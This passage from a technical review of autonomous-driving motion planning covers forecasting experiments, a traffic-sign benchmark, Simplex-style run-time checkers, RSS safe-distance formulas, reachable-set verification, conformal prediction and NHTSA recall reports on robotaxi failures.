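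Perfect forecasts never raised a score by more than 1.2 points, and on interPlan they lowered every score that could be compared. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when given the true future but avoided the same pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast. A learned planner's scoring is tuned to the errors in its usual forecasts, which may be why more accurate forecasts can make it perform worse.

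Removing forecasts hurt performance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2025 team found that PDM-Closed's score fell by more than 50 points on Val14, whereas Dauner and colleagues measured a fall from 92 to 86. The two teams probably removed the forecasts differently. The 2025 team set every forecast to zero, which a planner may not treat as an empty road.

The experiment does not show that forecasting is nearly solved or unimportant, because vehicles that follow IDM stay in their lanes and brake predictably, so constant speed is often a good guess. It also predicts only one future for each road user, which leaves out the hardest part of planning, preparing for several possible futures. Casas and colleagues, whose forecasts followed the lanes more closely, did reduce planned collisions with recorded traffic.

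The same study found that changing the car's own proposals had a much larger effect. The team replaced PDM-Closed's 15 proposals with 15 from learned models and kept the scoring formula. On interPlan, Diffusion Planner's proposals scored 25.8 and GameFormer's 4.0, compared with 41.9 for the originals. Only a method that started from PDM's proposals and varied them did better, at 57.4.

They then added hand-written proposals for every lane along the route. Each follows a smooth speed curve $v(t)=c_0+c_1t+c_2t^2+c_3t^3$ that starts at the car's current speed and acceleration and ends at the target speed with zero acceleration. These four conditions determine the four coefficients. With 60 proposals, the interPlan score rose to 63.7. Sixty proposals in the original lane scored 43.0, so the gain came from the variety of the proposals, not their number. On Val14, the score fell slightly, from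 92.8 to 91.5.

Hand-written proposals that include lane changes scored 64 on interPlan, the same as SAH-Drive, which combines a diffusion model with a three-part switch.

### Traffic signs as executable rules

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners obey traffic signs, including no-entry signs, which Val14 and interPlan do not test. It encodes the rules for 34 Russian signs, each with an automatic checker, and evaluates 17 planners on 5,800 scenes. The scenes use real Moscow road layouts and place the sign where obeying it requires a decision. For example, the shorter of two routes to the destination may have a no-entry sign. The main score is the share of runs in which the car both obeys the sign and arrives, averaged over 29 types of scene.

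Eight standard planners scored between 2.9 and 9.0 per cent. The team then added rule constraints to them without changing their networks. Inside the area a sign governs, the constraints limit what the car may do, for example by forcing it to brake hard before a stop line. They change the planner's actions directly, whereas an independent checker accepts or rejects a finished trajectory.

| Planner | Standard | With rule constraints | Retrained |
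|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 7.2% | 76.9% | – |
| Four IDM variants | 8.8–9.0% | 64.3–64.8% | – |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 3.2% | 77.4% | – |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% | – |
| PlanT-2 (imitates recorded driving) | 5.9% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

The standard planners' results in the first column are less bad than they look, because these planners had no explicit access to the sign rules. They could obey the signs only by chance or habit, and the scenes offered short cuts that the signs prohibited. CaRL reached its destination in 74 per cent of runs, more than any other standard planner, but had the lowest combined score, because a planner that is good at reaching its destination will take the prohibited short cut.

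The seventeenth planner is a retrained version of PlanT-2. Smirnova and colleagues produced its training examples in four steps:

1. They ran all eight rule-constrained planners on 23,200 training scenes, on different maps from the test scenes.
2. They kept only runs that obeyed the sign and arrived, and changed the starting conditions and tried again when a planner failed.
3. They ranked the successful runs by a mix of speed and comfort, with speed counting for more, and kept up to two per scene. This gave 36,828 trajectories.
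4. They gave PlanT-2 an input for the type of sign and a memory of the sign currently in force, which added 0.4 per cent to its size, and trained it to copy the trajectories.

The score rose from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent. To check that the network used the signs, the researchers hid each sign's type but left the plate in place as an unlabelled object. On a sample of 580 test scenes, the score fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent.

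### Rules at run time and rules as teachers

The three versions of PlanT-2 allow a fairly direct comparison between enforcing a rule while driving and using it to produce lessons.

| Type of scene | Standard | Rules enforced while driving | Retrained on rule-following examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 5.8% | 82.6% | 57.2% |
| Speed limits | 29.8% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 0.7% | 79.6% | 90.8% |
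| Route restrictions | 1.1% | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Runs with a collision (all types) | 43.3% | 28.5% | 12.0% |

Enforcement is much better for giving way, where the right moment to go depends on what others are doing. Retraining is better for detours and forbidden turns, because a constraint can stop the car from entering a road but does not teach the planner to drive the alternative route well. The retrained network copied complete successful drives from eight planners, some of which were better than PlanT-2 at reaching the destination. This may also explain its lower collision rate.

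The retrained planner obeyed the sign in 96.6 per cent of runs, but in 24.7 per cent of all runs it obeyed and never arrived. The planners with enforced rules obeyed in 94.3 to 98.4 per cent. They did not consistently do better, which is surprising because they had exact information about each sign. A rule in the code doesn't guarantee compliance if the car can't carry out the action in time or if the constraint covers only part of the manoeuvre.

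The two uses differ more in how easily they adapt to change. Editing an enforced rule is still quicker than retraining a network, but the rule-constrained planners narrow the gap because new training examples can be generated automatically. Each of six other countries has equivalents for between 84 and 100 per cent of the 34 signs, so most of the work would carry over. The two uses can be combined, and the obvious next experiment is to enforce the rules on the retrained planner, which Smirnova and colleagues did not try.

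All of these planners received the type and meaning of each sign as data, so the scores don't reflect errors in reading signs. The scenes also test one sign at a time.

### New cities and imprecise steering

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested planners built on nuPlan's American and Singaporean data in 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco. The scenes were converted from drone recordings and have many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own. In a separate test, they added random errors lasting about half a second to the car's steering and acceleration, as a crosswind might cause. The table shows results with replayed traffic.

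| Planner | Val14 | New cities | Progress in new cities, relative to the recorded driver | Val14 with strong steering and acceleration errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 70.5 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 87.1 |
| PLUTO (learned, with rule-based refinement) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 42.7 |

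Canevaro and colleagues describe PDM-Closed as failing conservatively, because it made little progress but matched or beat the other planners on collisions. But with reacting traffic, it still caused a collision in about 10 per cent of the new scenes, compared with about 2 per cent on Val14 in the 2026 hybrid study.

The scoring rules also worked poorly in the new scenes. Replayed human drivers scored only 65 under nuPlan's original limits, mostly because safe manoeuvres broke a threshold. The team therefore relaxed the limits, for example from 0.3 to 3 metres for leaving the drivable area, and the humans' score rose to about 90. If PDM-Closed's internal formula kept the stricter limits, it would reject paths that local drivers use every day.

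CaRL's training reward covers progress, safety and comfort, much like PDM-Closed's formula. In unfamiliar cities, this kind of rule worked better for training a network than for ranking 15 paths in one lane. But a network trained this way learns only what the reward includes. The CaRL planner in the traffic-sign tests was trained on rewards for completing its route, and it scored 2.9 per cent.

CaRL had an advantage in the steering test because reinforcement learning involves random exploration, so the network often had to recover from its own mistakes during training. PDM-Closed coped better with steering errors than the three planners that imitate recorded driving, because each new set of proposals leads back towards the lane. Under the same errors, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

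## Checking the car's own trajectory while it drives

A planner that scores its own proposals can still choose a dangerous one, because its scoring formula may have no term for the danger or a learned component may produce something that never came up in testing. Many engineers therefore put a run-time checker between the planner and the steering. If a trajectory fails the check, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre instead. The safety argument then rests mainly on the checker and the fallback, which are much simpler than the planner.

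### Simple software that can overrule complex software

Lui Sha described this design, called the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), the system switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, which gives it the abilities of the first and the safety of the second.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this kind of check with the example of sorting a list. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead,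 so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

There is no simple test for whether a steering command is the right one. For control systems, Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which is whether a simple backup controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, even a poor one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

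The design works only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, and if the simple component always runs in time. Engineers also call it a doer/checker design, with the planner as the doer. A car's fallback usually only stops the car or moves it into a free lane, whereas the 747 control laws can keep flying the aircraft.

### One cycle of the check

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a checker that repeats the following steps in every planning cycle:

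1. The planner supplies an intended trajectory, usually based on the most probable movements of other road users.
2. The checker calculates every position that each detected road user could occupy over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the latest point on the intended trajectory from which the car could still avoid all of those positions, and plans a fallback manoeuvre from there.
4. It joins the first part of the intended trajectory to the fallback and tests the result for overlaps. The test allows for sensor noise and for the car's own steering errors.
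5. If the joined trajectory passes, the car follows it and the software stores it. If it fails, the car continues along the trajectory from the previous cycle.

In normal driving, the car never reaches the fallback part, because a newly approved trajectory replaces the old one first.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The checker approves one second of normal driving followed by a stop short of the pedestrian. A quarter of a second later the pedestrian steps into the road, and the checker can't find a fallback for the planner's new trajectory. The car then follows the trajectory approved earlier, which already allowed for the pedestrian stepping out. It drives on for another three quarters of a second and then brakes, unless the checker approves a new trajectory first.

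Failing to find a new fallback is therefore not an emergency in itself. Pek and Althoff prove this by induction in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The car starts at a standstill, where staying put is a valid fallback. If it has a valid trajectory in one cycle, then in the next it either gets a new one or keeps the old one. The stored trajectory has to end in a state the car can remain in indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. Being collision-free isn't enough, since the trajectory could end with the car at full speed one metre behind a lorry.

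Pek and colleagues store the trajectory in redundant memory, so the car can still follow it if the checker crashes.

The proof no longer applies if another road user does something that the checker ruled out. The stored fallback may then lead to a collision, and there may be no safe trajectory at all. In such cases, Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* lets the car swerve over a lane line to avoid an object that suddenly appears in front of it, provided that this doesn't cause another crash. A checker that treated every traffic rule as a hard constraint would prevent the swerve.

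In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies a planned trajectory and a fallback. One verifier tests whether the planned trajectory is physically possible and obeys traffic rules, and another tests the fallback against the worst movements other road users could make. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019), the check comes before the decision. A learned policy decides at a junction whether to wait or to go with one of three accelerations, but the software first predicts the other vehicles' positions and removes any option that would overlap with them. If no option for going is left, the car waits, which is easy because it is already stopped.

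### A safe distance to the car ahead

A simple checker can test a single quantity, such as the gap to the vehicle in front. The best-known formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They don't try to prevent every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. Their aim is that the car never causes one. They turn the legal idea of reasonable care into five rules:

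- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The worst case is that the front car brakes at $a_{\text{ahead}}$, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $a_{\text{own}}$, the weakest braking it promises to apply. The rear car stays behind the front car if the gap is at least

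$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{ahead}}}\right).$$

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, own braking of 4 and braking ahead of 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 metres per second. It then needs another 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres. The gap must therefore be at least

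$$7.9+34.0-14.1\approx 27.8\ \text{metres}.$$

If the gap is smaller than this, the situation is dangerous and the car has to make a "proper response". During the response time it can do anything within its acceleration limit, and after that it must brake at $a_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works is also by induction, since each dangerous period ends without a collision and the next one starts from a safe gap.

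The software calculates this separately for each nearby vehicle, which keeps it fast, and applies the strictest limit. A similar formula gives the safe distance to the side. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short, so a car alongside in the next lane doesn't trigger braking. For two cars driving towards each other in the same lane, the model adds their stopping distances. With the numbers above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², they need to be at least 83.8 metres apart.

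The 27.8 metres is close to what German drivers are taught, which is to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in kilometres per hour, or 27 metres at this speed. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the braking values for German motorway recordings so that the formula roughly matches this advice. The three-second rule, common in the United States, gives 45 metres. Drivers in American recordings fall short of it by about 10 per cent on average, according to *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), so a checker that enforced it would probably object to much normal driving.

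The formula can make the self-driving car brake hard when another driver cuts in. Suppose a car moves in 12 metres ahead at 15 metres per second and keeps that speed. The gap is less than half the safe distance, so after its response time the self-driving car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for nearly a second, slowing to about 11.6 metres per second before the gap counts as safe again. A human driver might only ease off the accelerator. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, acknowledges that proper responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

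### Choosing the braking values

The guarantee holds only if the car ahead brakes no harder than $a_{\text{ahead}}$. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required gap in the example is 30.7 metres, and a car that kept exactly 27.8 metres could hit it. Engineers could raise the assumed value, but that lengthens the gap. In the extreme case, the car ahead is assumed to be standing still, and the gap becomes 41.9 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car prepared for the car ahead to brake like a race car would always keep a very long distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Huang, Elli and colleagues, in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, propose a way to fit them to recordings of everyday driving.

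*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) adds a term to the formula for cases where a rear car with better brakes hits the front car while both are still moving. The original formula misses these collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4. The rear car then stops in less distance than the front car, and the original formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car is still faster when it starts to brake, and it gains 2.4 metres on the front car before their speeds match.

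Differences in road surface have a much larger effect. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds. They express braking as a fraction of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity. Braking at 1$g$ is a very hard stop on a dry road.

| Hardest braking by the car ahead | Own braking 0.05–0.1$g$ | Own braking 0.3–0.4$g$ | Own braking 0.6–1.0$g$ |
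|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3$g$ | 621.0 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.7–1.0$g$ | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Over 1$g$ | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

The left column is for a car on ice. A car that always prepared for the worst case in the table would keep more than 700 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If every car did this, a lane could carry about 120 cars an hour at this speed, compared with about 2,000 with gaps of 40.5 metres.

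Koopman and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the car's operational design domain, the places and conditions in which it is designed to drive, into many small regions. One region might be flat, dry motorway, and another a hill that may have ice. Each region has its own limits on braking, and engineers can prove that the gap is safe within those limits. The car switches between regions as conditions change, sometimes in advance, such as before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The software could still pick the wrong region, for example by treating a road with an unseen patch of ice as dry, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

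Proofs of the model have become more rigorous. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies its safety conditions and implements them in tested code. Such work removes mistakes in the mathematics and code, but the braking values are still assumptions about other cars and the road.

In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye proposes a version of the model for cars with human drivers and estimates that the system would prevent about 99 per cent of crashes into the vehicle ahead. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than a trial, and it assumes that the sensors fail in less than 1 per cent of dangerous situations.

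### Every position another road user could reach

The following-distance formula assumes one worst case, hard braking by the vehicle ahead. Checkers based on reachable sets instead calculate everything another road user could do within stated limits. Althoff and Dolan tried this method in test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

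Let $x$ be the state of another vehicle, such as its position and speed, and let $u$ be its driver's control input. The vehicle moves according to $\dot x=f(x,u)$. Its reachable set at time $t$ is

$$R(t)=\{\,x(t)\ :\ x(0)\in X_0,\ u(\tau)\in U\ \text{for all}\ \tau\le t\,\},$$

where $X_0$ contains every starting state that is consistent with the sensor readings, and $U$ contains every input that the driver could apply. Adding the vehicle's length and width gives the occupancy set $O(t)$, which is all the ground that the vehicle might cover at time $t$. A trajectory passes if the ground that the self-driving car might cover never overlaps with the occupancy set of any other road user at the same time.

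Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and can speed up or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. After one second, its centre lies somewhere in a stretch of road 5 metres long. After two seconds the stretch is 20 metres long, and after three it is 42.5 metres. If steering is included, the set of possible positions also spreads sideways. Over a long enough forecast, the set would block the whole road.

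Pek and colleagues limit this growth with four assumptions about other road users:

- Their acceleration stays below a set maximum.
- They do not reverse in a lane.
- They stop accelerating at a set speed.
- They move only into lanes that run in the same direction.

Assuming a top speed of 13.9 metres per second reduces the 42.5 metres in the example to about 30. If a driver breaks one of these assumptions, the software drops that assumption for that driver and recalculates the set.

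This adjustment can come too late. In the earlier junction example, an oncoming driver makes an illegal left turn across the car's lane. The occupancy set doesn't include that turn until the driver has started to break a rule. At 10 metres per second, the self-driving car needs about 13 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time if the turn begins 10 metres ahead. The software could always include every physically possible turn, but the set would then include swerves across the centre line, and the checker would hardly ever approve passing an oncoming car on an ordinary two-way road.

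A gentler fallback stop takes longer, so the checker has to look further ahead, where the sets are larger and more trajectories fail. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses braking of 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

Swerving often needs less room than braking. With the speeds and braking values of the 27.8-metre example, Pek and Althoff's formula gives a braking distance of 21.6 metres, which is shorter than the RSS figure because the formula leaves out acceleration during the response time. If the next lane is free, the car can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, and its steering responds in 0.3 seconds, then a 3.5-metre lane change takes 1.6 seconds. The car needs a gap of only about 10.5 metres to complete it before reaching the braking vehicle. A checker that allows swerving can therefore wait longer before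 overriding the planner.

### Test drives and false alarms

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with their checker in a BMW test car. For some, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. This planner accelerated to about 10 metres per second without reacting to a foam car in the lane. The checker let it drive for seven seconds and then stopped the car directly in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the test car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The test car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, but the scenes were simple and the moving road users were partly simulated.

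To find out how often the checker would interfere in real traffic, they recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They then ran the checker on the recordings as if the human's steering and braking had come from a planner. They published the results of the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) failed. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand.

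| Why the check failed | Number | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was very uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian stepped into the road | 3 | Justified |
| The software had no right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| The software failed to find a fallback that existed | 14 | False alarm |
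| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

The 54 false alarms are 0.9 per cent of the checks, which the car makes several times a second. Over an average drive of 23 minutes, they add up to roughly 12 seconds. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds, so there were probably at least seven separate ones, or one every three or four minutes. Pek and Althoff estimate that even the longest would have slowed the car by only 30 per cent, and they don't think passengers would immediately notice.

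The total also depends on whether the 18 uncertain cases count as false alarms. A checker should refuse a trajectory when it can't tell what is ahead, but if nothing dangerous was there, passengers would experience the refusal as a false alarm. Counting all 18 would raise the total to 72.

The 33 right-of-way cases would be easy to remove. In one, the car began to turn right while an oncoming vehicle was allowed to turn left, and the checker assumed that the oncoming driver might cut across. With a right-of-way rule, the software would assume that the driver waits, which would reduce false alarms but leave the car less protected against a driver who doesn't wait.

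Later tests used more demanding scenes. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), the car executed only safe trajectories in critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, even with a planner that had no information about other road users. In TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff said the checker caused no loss of driving performance in the simulations. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to decisions made by a language model. It uses occupancy sets to prevent collisions and the most probable trajectories of other vehicles to rule out traffic violations, so a wrong forecast can lead to a traffic violation but should not lead to a collision.

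The check is also fast, with Pek and colleagues reporting 14 to 16 milliseconds for a complete cycle on a modest computer. Their prototype has only a few thousand lines of code, short enough for software tools to prove that it matches its specification.

### Sets with a statistical guarantee

A third option, between a forecaster's six candidates and a full reachable set, is to learn a set of possible paths from data and widen it until it contains the true path at a chosen rate. The planner avoids everything in the set.

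One common way to do this is conformal prediction. Suppose a forecaster is tested on 999 scenes it wasn't trained on, and its errors are sorted from smallest to largest. If the software draws a margin equal to the 990th error around each new forecast, the true path will fall inside the margin with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The forecaster can be any kind of neural network, but a less accurate one gets a wider margin.

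Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, tested conformal prediction but found a related method easier to use. They took more than 140,000 three-second recordings from a motorway in California and reduced them to 17 typical paths. A network gives each path a score between 0 and 1. They then used a separate set of recordings to lower the threshold for each path until the network marked every path that a driver really took as possible. The guarantee has the form

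$$\Pr\big(\text{miss rate}>\varepsilon\big)\le 1\%,$$

where the miss rate is the share of new cases in which the driver takes a path that the network had ruled out.

| Recordings used to set the thresholds | Guaranteed miss rate ($\varepsilon$) | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15,946 | 0.19% | 0.093% |
| 31,893 | 0.077% | 0.05% |
| 63,786 | 0.039% | 0.016% |

The guarantee holds if the recordings and the new cases are independent samples from the same distribution. Driving breaks this condition. Motorway recordings from one place poorly represent a snowy street in another city. Other drivers also react to the self-driving car, so its own behaviour can produce situations that were rare in the recordings. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the misses could be concentrated in rare manoeuvres, which matter most for safety.

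Even the best rate in the table, 0.016 per cent, is high for a car in service. A car that makes a new three-second forecast for ten vehicles every three seconds makes 12,000 forecasts an hour, and at that rate about two would miss the true path. Chen and colleagues accept that their rates are not yet low enough for real driving, but add that an unexpected manoeuvre doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

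Isele and colleagues similarly assume that other drivers' behavior follows a probability distribution and that those drivers are not trying to cause harm. They set a wide margin around each predicted position and use this assumption to estimate how rarely a vehicle will leave it.

### Checkers in commercial cars

The validation layer in Waymo's robotaxis is the most prominent checker of this kind on public roads. It checks proposed trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, but Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to do so.

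Whether the layer counts as non-learned therefore depends on the test. Software can use a short formula, with no information about other road users, to check whether a trajectory turns too sharply for the tyres. A red-light test can also be an explicit rule, but it relies on a trained network to identify the signal's colour. For a police officer's hand signals, the judgement itself probably has to be learned, because nobody can write down every gesture. A learned judgement lacks even the conditional guarantee of an explicit rule, and engineers can only measure how often it is wrong. Waymo's posts don't specify which tests are learned and which are explicit rules.

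The same distinction affects how independent the checks are from the planner. The World Decoder in Waymo's foundation model supplies both trajectories and validation signals, so a misread traffic light could affect both, but it would not affect the formula for tyre grip. In Sha's terms, a fault in the complex software could reach the checker. Waymo also says that the model's explicit outputs, such as objects and lanes, allow strong validation while the car is driving. This helps if the planner makes a bad choice in a scene the model has perceived correctly, but much less if the model has missed a pedestrian.

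Academic checkers have the same weakness. Pek and Althoff's software is independent of the planner, but it takes its list of obstacles from the car's own perception and assumes that perception detects each one as soon as it comes into view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this by requiring at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect every object.

Mobileye's check is closer to the ideal of a check with no learned parts, because its following-distance rule is an explicit formula. Mobileye calls its safety model a "safety seal" on the car's decisions. By 2019, the model was running in the test fleet of Mobileye and its then parent company Intel, according to Koopman and colleagues. Aurora's "invariants" are also written rules.

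A learned checker can detect dangers that are hard to put into a formula, but it tends to raise more false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tests such a checker on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, where it raised false alarms in 8.29 per cent of frames. A filter that smooths the alarms over time reduced this to 0.98 per cent. Such filters can also delay a genuine alarm, and at 15 metres per second the car travels another 1.5 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

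## What has gone wrong on public roads

Regulators' files are the best evidence of how self-driving cars fail in service, rather than in simulation. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its self-driving software files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. These recalls rarely take cars off the road, because the company usually owns the whole fleet and sends it new software, often before filing the report.

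Companies write their own recall reports, so each report gives the company's account of the fault. The form has a field for the cause, but Cruise and Waymo gave none there in their reports on an articulated bus, a towed truck, school buses and freeway construction zones. Their only information about the cause is in a few sentences describing the defect. The companies don't say whether the faulty part was a trained network or hand-written code, so any claim that a map or a traffic rule would have prevented a failure is an inference.

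### Wrong forecasts

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed down. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

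A short delay can cause a crash like this. Suppose the car is 10 metres behind the bus, both are travelling at 8 metres per second, and the bus brakes to a stop at 2 metres per second squared. If the car starts braking two seconds after the bus, it must brake at just over 3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it starts after three seconds, it must brake at 16 metres per second squared, which is more than its tyres can supply.

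A lane rule would not have helped, because a bus that keeps going in its lane breaks no rule. But the rear section was in view, so a run-time checker with Mobileye's following-distance formula would have measured the gap to it and allowed for the bus braking hard, regardless of the forecast. The checker would probably have slowed the car earlier, although the report doesn't include speeds or distances. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 vehicles two days after the crash.

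Waymo reported a wrong forecast in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was illegally driving straight along a center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

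Waymo states that its software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, but not what it predicted. One possible error is to assume that a vehicle moves along the line of its body. If a pickup sits 15 degrees off the direction of travel and moves at 10 metres per second, that assumption shifts it sideways by

$$20\sin 15^\circ\approx 5.2\ \text{metres}$$

in two seconds, which is more than a lane's width. The real pickup stayed where it was relative to the tow truck.

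Lane-based corrections would have helped little because the pickup straddled two lanes, so no single centreline described its path. A rule that vehicles turn from a turning lane would have made the forecast worse. A distance check on the pickup's measured position might have stopped the car, since part of the pickup was already in the car's lane. The second contact also shows that fleet cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same unusual situation. Waymo had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

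In 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a fault similar to Cruise's, in which its software predicted that a vehicle would keep moving when it was about to stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E029*, Zoox describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. Above 40 miles per hour, the robotaxi might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into its lane, and plan its path accordingly. In the crash that led to the recall, the robotaxi braked hard but still hit the other car, Carrier Management (2025) reports. NHTSA lists 270 affected vehicles, with repairs to the driverless fleet complete by 17 April 2025.

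Such an error is harder to correct at higher speeds. The car in the earlier junction example could stop within 13 metres from 10 metres per second, but it would need about 36 metres from 40 miles per hour.

A traffic rule might have improved this forecast. A driver leaving a driveway normally has to give way, so a wrapper that reweights candidate trajectories by legality would have favoured the one in which the car stopped. But as with the illegal left turn, it would also remove the warning when a driver pulls out anyway.

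Braking too readily can also be dangerous. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 258 Zoox vehicles after two of them braked unexpectedly and were involved in rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. It closed the investigation in April 2025, after Zoox recalled the software.

### Poles, gates, floods and lane lines

In June 2024 Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles because they could fail to avoid "a pole or similar object" (*Ads software error may cause crash*, 2024). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defines the affected system as software from before the 29 May 2024 release and a map from before the 4 June update. Waymo therefore changed the map as well as the code, which suggests that the old map lacked something that would have kept the cars away from poles. If so, checking the planned path against a corrected map could have caught the fault, but only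 for poles that the map accounts for.

Gates and chains are harder to handle with a map. The road under a closed gate is still drivable area, so a path through the gate passes a map check unless somebody has recorded the gate and whether it is shut. The car has to detect the barrier itself. Waymo's May 2025 recall covered 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit such barriers, according to *Software may cause vehicle to hit roadway barrier* (2025). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recall applies to software older than the 7 November 2024 release, which came out about six months before Waymo filed the recall.

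In May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might "slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to drive through, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An explicit rule to stop before such a lane could have acted on that detection, but its threshold would be hard to set because the car can't easily judge water depth and stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. While working on a permanent remedy, Waymo limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Both measures keep the car away from floods but don't improve how it responds to one.

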